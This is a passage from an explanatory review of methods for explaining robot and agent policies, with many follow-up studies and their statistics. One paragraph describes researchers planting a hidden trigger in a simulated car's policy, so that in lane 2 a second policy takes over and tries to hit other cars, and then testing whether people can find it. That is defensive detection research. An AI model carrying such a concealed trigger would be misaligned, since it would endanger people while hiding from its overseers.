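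Predicates can also be wrong because the data behind them is wrong. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) built a graph from 830 short drives by a self-driving car. They defined goals such as keeping to a lane and used the graph to estimate how likely the car was to fulfil each one from a given state. They could attribute at least one goal to the car 75.7% of the time, with an expected fulfilment rate of 92.0%. But in one drive, the graph indicated an intention to change lanes only after the car had started to do so. The team traced this to a lane divider missing from the map, which had given the car's position predicates the wrong values.

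The 92.0% doesn't rule out such errors, because Montese and colleagues calculated it from the graph's own probabilities. They found the error by comparing the graph's output with the actual scene.

### Testing what a sentence predicts

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) test the text of an explanation by turning it into predictions. They trained three agents for a survival game, with rewards that favoured finding diamonds, collecting items or leaving monsters alone. A language model reads an explanation of one agent's behaviour and writes five predictions. Each prediction consists of a change to the game state and the action that the explanation implies the agent will take after it. A program makes the change, runs the agent and checks whether it takes that action.

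Explanations from a language model without extra tools scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of their predictions came true. The best existing approach reached 20%. Kim and colleagues' system reached 46%. It split a draft into separate claims, tested the doubtful ones on the agent, and removed or rewrote those that failed. Asking the model to reflect on its draft without these tests gave 18%. The scores can be used to compare methods, but they aren't the percentage of true statements, and the tests may be easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims.

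A programmer could test Hayes and Shah's inspection sentence, which leaves out the detection condition, in the same way. She could run the controller in a simulator, starting with the feed on and an undetected part within reach. If the robot doesn't inspect the part, the sentence is an overstatement. The new observation then goes into the behaviour model, and the minimiser can no longer drop the condition.

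## Later versions and tests with people

A simulator run can show that a sentence about a robot is false, but researchers have to test people to learn whether a worker would understand the sentence or gain anything from it. Boggess and colleagues ran such tests in 2022, after adapting the 2017 method for teams of robots.

### Teams of robots

Boggess and colleagues used a search-and-rescue game in which a flying robot and two ground robots must rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and put out a fire. The rescue needs the flying robot and one ground robot, the obstacle needs both ground robots, and any robot can fight the fire. The researchers first tried the 2017 method almost unchanged, joining the predicates of all three robots into one long string. According to the program, the flying robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and the first ground robot doesn't detect the fire,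 or when it detects the victim and the first ground robot doesn't detect the obstacle.

The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue and are in the answer only because they happened to separate the recorded states. The answer also leaves out the ground robot that has to help, because the program counted every state in which the flying robot attempted a rescue, whatever the other robots were doing.

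Larger teams also took too long. With four robots in the search-and-rescue game, the minimiser hadn't finished after an hour, and it also ran out of time with nine agents in a foraging game and 19 robots in a warehouse. (Four agents in either of those other games took only three or four seconds.)

Boggess and colleagues' solution was a relevance filter, which looks up the robots, predicates and joint actions that matter to a question before the minimiser starts. For the rescue question, it keeps all three robots but only the two predicates about the victim, and it counts a state only if the flying robot and a ground robot attempt the rescue together. This shortens the string from 18 bits to 6, leaving 64 possible combinations. With the filter, the four-robot question took 31 milliseconds and the 19-robot question took 3.9 seconds.

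However, the designer has to tell the filter which tasks need which robots, so an answer about cooperation partly repeats what the designer already knew. The filter could also hide a fault. For example, a flaw in training might make the flying robot ignore the victim whenever another robot sees a fire. The unfiltered answer might include the fire, but the filtered one can't, because the designer has ruled it irrelevant.

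Boggess and colleagues then recruited 116 people through university mailing lists. Each person answered six questions using filtered explanations and six using unfiltered ones. In a typical question, they saw a map and an explanation and had to say whether a certain robot would rescue the victim there. They answered an average of 5.2 out of 6 correctly with the filter and 2.3 without it.

The score of 2.3 looks like the result of guessing, so the unfiltered explanations apparently didn't help people answer. In the published sample questions, the "when" and "why not" questions have yes-or-no answers and the "what" question has six options. If all the questions were like these, someone choosing at random would get about 4 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/6 = 2.3 right.

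The filtered ones clearly did, but the test suited them. Participants had to apply a sentence to a map, and Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that the unfiltered sentences didn't always contain the information about cooperation that the questions required. (Their significance test also appears to treat all 1,392 answers as independent, although each person gave twelve. The gap is so wide that this probably doesn't matter.)

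The same people also answered questions about the order of the team's tasks, using either a chart or an animation. They averaged 1.8 out of 2 with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. Their ratings of the two differed significantly on only one of seven measures, so people's satisfaction with an explanation may be a poor guide to how well they understand it.

### Robots that act independently

In the 2022 version, a joint policy chooses actions for the whole team using the states of all the robots. Many real robots sense only what is near them, choose their own actions and don't share a clock. Boggess, Kraus and Feng adapted the method for such teams in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026).

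The main difficulty is working out the order of events. Suppose one robot finishes task A and then task C, while another finishes task B. The program can tell from their logs that A came before C, but not whether B did. It combines the logs into a Hasse diagram, a graph whose arrows run from earlier tasks to later ones. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown. In this example, the explanation states that A must come before C and that B may need to.

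Here, "may" means the order is uncertain, not that the robots sometimes skip B. Even "must" is based only on the recorded runs, so it has the same weakness as "because" in the 2017 answers.

For comparison, Boggess and colleagues ran the 2017 method on each robot separately and merged the results. The table gives the number of conditions in answers to "when" questions.

| Task | Robots | New method | Of these, "may" conditions | Merged 2017 answers |
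|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 11 | 2 | 54 |
| Foraging | 9 | 24 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 153 | 153 | 267 |
| Opening doors with pressure plates | 7 | 11 | 3 | 20 |

The new answers are much shorter, partly because merging separate answers makes the baseline long. But an answer with 153 conditions is still too long for a warehouse worker to read, especially if each condition only "may" apply. For "what" questions, the new answers listed more tasks than the baseline in all eight comparisons. In five of the eight, they included tasks that only might come next.

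Boggess and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on 21 people, with two questions of each type per method. The new explanations led to more correct answers, with effect sizes of 2.16 for "when" questions, 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what". Each effect size is the average improvement divided by how much the improvement varied from person to person, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

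The questions help explain these unusually large effects. One asked participants to select every task that could come next. The new explanation listed both certain and possible tasks, but the baseline listed only the certain ones, so a participant who read the baseline carefully and believed it would miss the merely possible ones.

Both studies compared the new method with a version of the 2017 method that Boggess and colleagues had adapted for teams. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the original works for a single robot at a conveyor belt. Neither study tested people who got no explanations, so it isn't clear how much better the explanations are than just watching the robots.

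Common sense may also have helped participants, since most people would expect a rescue robot beside a victim to attempt a rescue. To limit this, the study in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* replaced mud with yellow squares and recharge stations with green hexagons, so participants couldn't use what they already knew about mud to predict the robot's route.

### Finding a fault

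Hayes and Shah claim that their robots' answers help non-experts work out what has gone wrong. Testing this claim requires a different kind of study, in which people look for a fault. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) ran one in *ASQ-IT*, with answers given as videos instead of sentences.

A later system lets a person search recordings of an agent, a simulated car on a motorway. The person uses menus to describe how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. For example, the car might start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4. The program turns these choices into a formula in temporal logic, which can express the order of events, and finds clips that match. The menus use predicates much like Hayes and Shah's, but the person has to work out the explanation from the clips.

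Amitai and colleagues created a fault by combining two policies. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, when a second policy took over and tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students then had to find the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips of important moments chosen by a program called HIGHLIGHTS.

Four of the eight ASQ-IT users identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. With so few people, this is weak evidence that ASQ-IT is better. If the tools were equally good, a result at least this favourable to ASQ-IT would occur about 32% of the time.

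Before the students used the tools to check their ideas, the ASQ-IT group averaged 1.0 out of 3 points and the HIGHLIGHTS group 2.0. Afterwards, the averages were 1.9 and 1.4. Part of the HIGHLIGHTS group's drop may come from the scoring, because students could suggest several triggers at first but had to choose one at the end. But three of the five also rejected the correct trigger for a vaguer one, and members of the group complained that they couldn't call up the clips they needed to test an idea.

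The 2017 method might have failed on this fault. If the second policy stays in control after the car leaves lane 2, the car's behaviour depends on what happened earlier as well as on its current state. The same state could then come up both during normal driving and under the policy meant to crash the car. Without a predicate for whether the trigger has already occurred, no formula could distinguish the two cases.

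The students had all taken a course in AI or machine learning, so they weren't the non-experts Hayes and Shah had in mind. Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 laypeople for another study, but only to test whether they could understand the menus. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Two misunderstandings caused about 90% of the wrong answers. In one, some people weren't sure whether "behind" meant that the car was behind another car or had one behind it. Hayes and Shah's predicates could cause the same confusion, since a phrase that seems obvious to the programmer can mean the opposite to a worker.

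### What the robot is trying to do

Even a worker who understands every predicate may want a different kind of answer. *Intention-aware policy graphs* objects that the 2017 method's answers cover only immediate behaviour and ignore the agent's goals. A cook who puts a pot of water on the hob could truthfully explain that the pot was full and the hob was free, but someone who asks why probably wants to hear that the cook is making pasta.

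To provide such answers, a person first guesses what the agent might want. Each guess, or "desire", consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil the desire there. For the conveyor robot, one desire might be to release an inspected part when the arm is above the output bin. The program then uses the policy graph to calculate how likely the robot is to fulfil desire d from its current state s:

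I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of path)

The sum covers every path from s to a state where the robot could fulfil the desire, and a_d is the action that fulfils it. Suppose the robot inspects the part with probability 0.9, then moves it to the bin with probability 0.8 and releases it with probability 0.95. If this is the only path, the value is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. The user also chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, and the program counts any value above it as an intention.

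This also gives the robot a new way to answer "Why did you inspect that part?" Inspecting the part raises the value to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Since the inspection made delivery more likely, the robot can say it inspected the part in order to deliver it.

The team tried this on agents in the Overcooked kitchens with a threshold of 0.5. For one agent, the program found an intention 77% of the time, with an expected fulfilment rate of 91%. In another kitchen, the agents that delivered soup had an identifiable intention only about 15% of the time because they appeared idle for most of the game. In one game, the program found no intention for about 80 steps, which led the team to discover that the agent was stuck because its partner wasn't passing it a plate.

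A gap can also mean that nobody thought of the right desire, in which case the answers may be badly misleading. In one drive that Montese and colleagues studied, another car cut in without signalling and the self-driving car braked. Their list of desires didn't include avoiding obstacles. When they asked why the car would brake, the program answered that braking helped with a lane change to the left, with a 0.2 probability of an expected increase of 0.008. A plain 2017-style sentence about an object ahead might have been more useful. Montese and colleagues recognised that a desire was missing, and they planned to add more desires and test the explanations on non-experts.

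### From explaining to coaching

Hayes moved to the University of Colorado Boulder and, with his student Aaquib Tabrez, began to use predicates to correct other agents' behaviour. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) describes SPEAR, a system that decides what to tell a person or another robot so that they act better.

SPEAR starts by watching someone and estimating which rewards they know about. In a burning building, for example, it infers which exits a person has discovered. It then simulates where the person is likely to go, finds the states where they would run into danger, and chooses phrases that cover those states. SPEAR was also demonstrated on two real robots, which couldn't just exchange reward numbers because they represented states differently. One was about to throw away an energy drink that belonged on the table. The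 other told it that there was "a Bad Reward when energy drink is in the trash", and it changed its plan.

To choose the phrases, SPEAR solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Here x_j is 1 if the system uses phrase j and 0 if it doesn't:

minimise Σ_j c_j x_j + L Σ_k Σ_j v_kj x_j

subject to Σ_j u_ij x_j ≥ 1 for every dangerous state i

Here c_j is the weight of phrase j, and L is the large penalty for covering the safe route. The value u_ij is 1 if phrase j covers dangerous state i, and v_kj is 1 if phrase j covers state k on the safe route.

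Tabrez and colleagues report that the 2017 minimisation took 60 to 120 seconds with ten predicates, while SPEAR could choose from nearly 10,000 in under 50 seconds. The comparison overstates SPEAR's advantage, because SPEAR works out in advance where each phrase is true and accepts approximate descriptions. SPEAR also counts a combination such as "in the central hallway and has a fire extinguisher" as a separate predicate. Thirteen basic predicates already have 2¹³ − 1 = 8,191 combinations, so a list of nearly 10,000 can come from a small number of basic predicates.

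The 2017 method isn't always that slow. Boggess and colleagues' unfiltered version handled 18 bits in 72 milliseconds on a laptop, although it had only 63 recorded states to describe. Running time depends heavily on the implementation and the recorded states, as well as on the number of predicates.

The people escaping from the fire were simulated agents on a 25 × 25 grid, and SPEAR's advice substantially increased their rewards. Tabrez (2024) wrote in *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming* that studies with human participants were in progress.

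Tabrez also summarises an earlier study that did compare giving explanations with giving none. People played a colour-based version of sudoku with a robot arm that could warn them about mistakes. The rate of irreversible mistakes was 20% when the robot explained the mistake they were about to make, and 80% when it gave no justification. The result is encouraging, but the robot was explaining an error in the person's plan, which is a different task from describing its own policy.

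In another of the group's studies, justifications based on the robot's policy made people decide faster and follow its advice more often, while those based on the environment made the robot seem more trustworthy and easier to understand. Following the advice only helps if the robot is right, so the group recommends policy-based justifications when the robot is highly competent or the person isn't highly competent.

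### Explanations from language models

All these systems still need someone to write predicates. Tabrez hopes that foundation models, large models trained on broad collections of data, will reduce this work, but warns that they also produce false information. People could rely on a false explanation when safety is at stake.

Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, removed the predicates and sentence templates. They trained a model with about three billion parameters to control a simple robot arm that moves objects on a board. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, and produces a description of the next step and codes for the arm's movement. It learned to write these descriptions from a dataset with almost 400,000 captions, so the method still needs labelled examples, but programmers don't have to define phrases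 such as "near the green star" in code.

Wulff and colleagues scored the descriptions by how many words they shared with the captions. The scores were about 0.5 out of 1 on one common measure and 0.15 on a stricter one that also compares phrases. The team notes that a good description can score low because it uses different words. For anyone who wants to know what the robot will do, a more serious limitation is that the measures compare the description with a caption of the expert's behaviour, not with the movement the model produces.

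The model's movements were much less convincing than its descriptions. Wulff and colleagues compared the direction of its movements with the expert's on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The averages ranged from −0.02 to 0.04 across tests that varied whether the model produced the words or the movement first and whether its input included the arm's position. A model like this could therefore describe a sensible next step and then move the arm in some other direction.

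Sentences from the 2017 method can also be wrong, but a programmer can trace each condition back to a predicate and a list of recorded states, which isn't possible with a language model's sentence. In Kim and colleagues' survival-game test, most predictions based on fluent explanations failed, which suggests that fluency is weak evidence of accuracy.

### The paper's place in the field

The University of Colorado's record for Hayes and Shah's paper listed 164 citations in June 2026. Reviewers classify its method differently. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues, cites it as an example of using symbolic rules to summarise a whole policy. Saulières instead uses it to illustrate one way of explaining a single action, and Amitai and colleagues group it with explanations of specific decisions. Each description fits part of the method, which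 covers questions about the whole policy, such as "When do you inspect parts?", and about single decisions, such as "Why didn't you inspect that part?"
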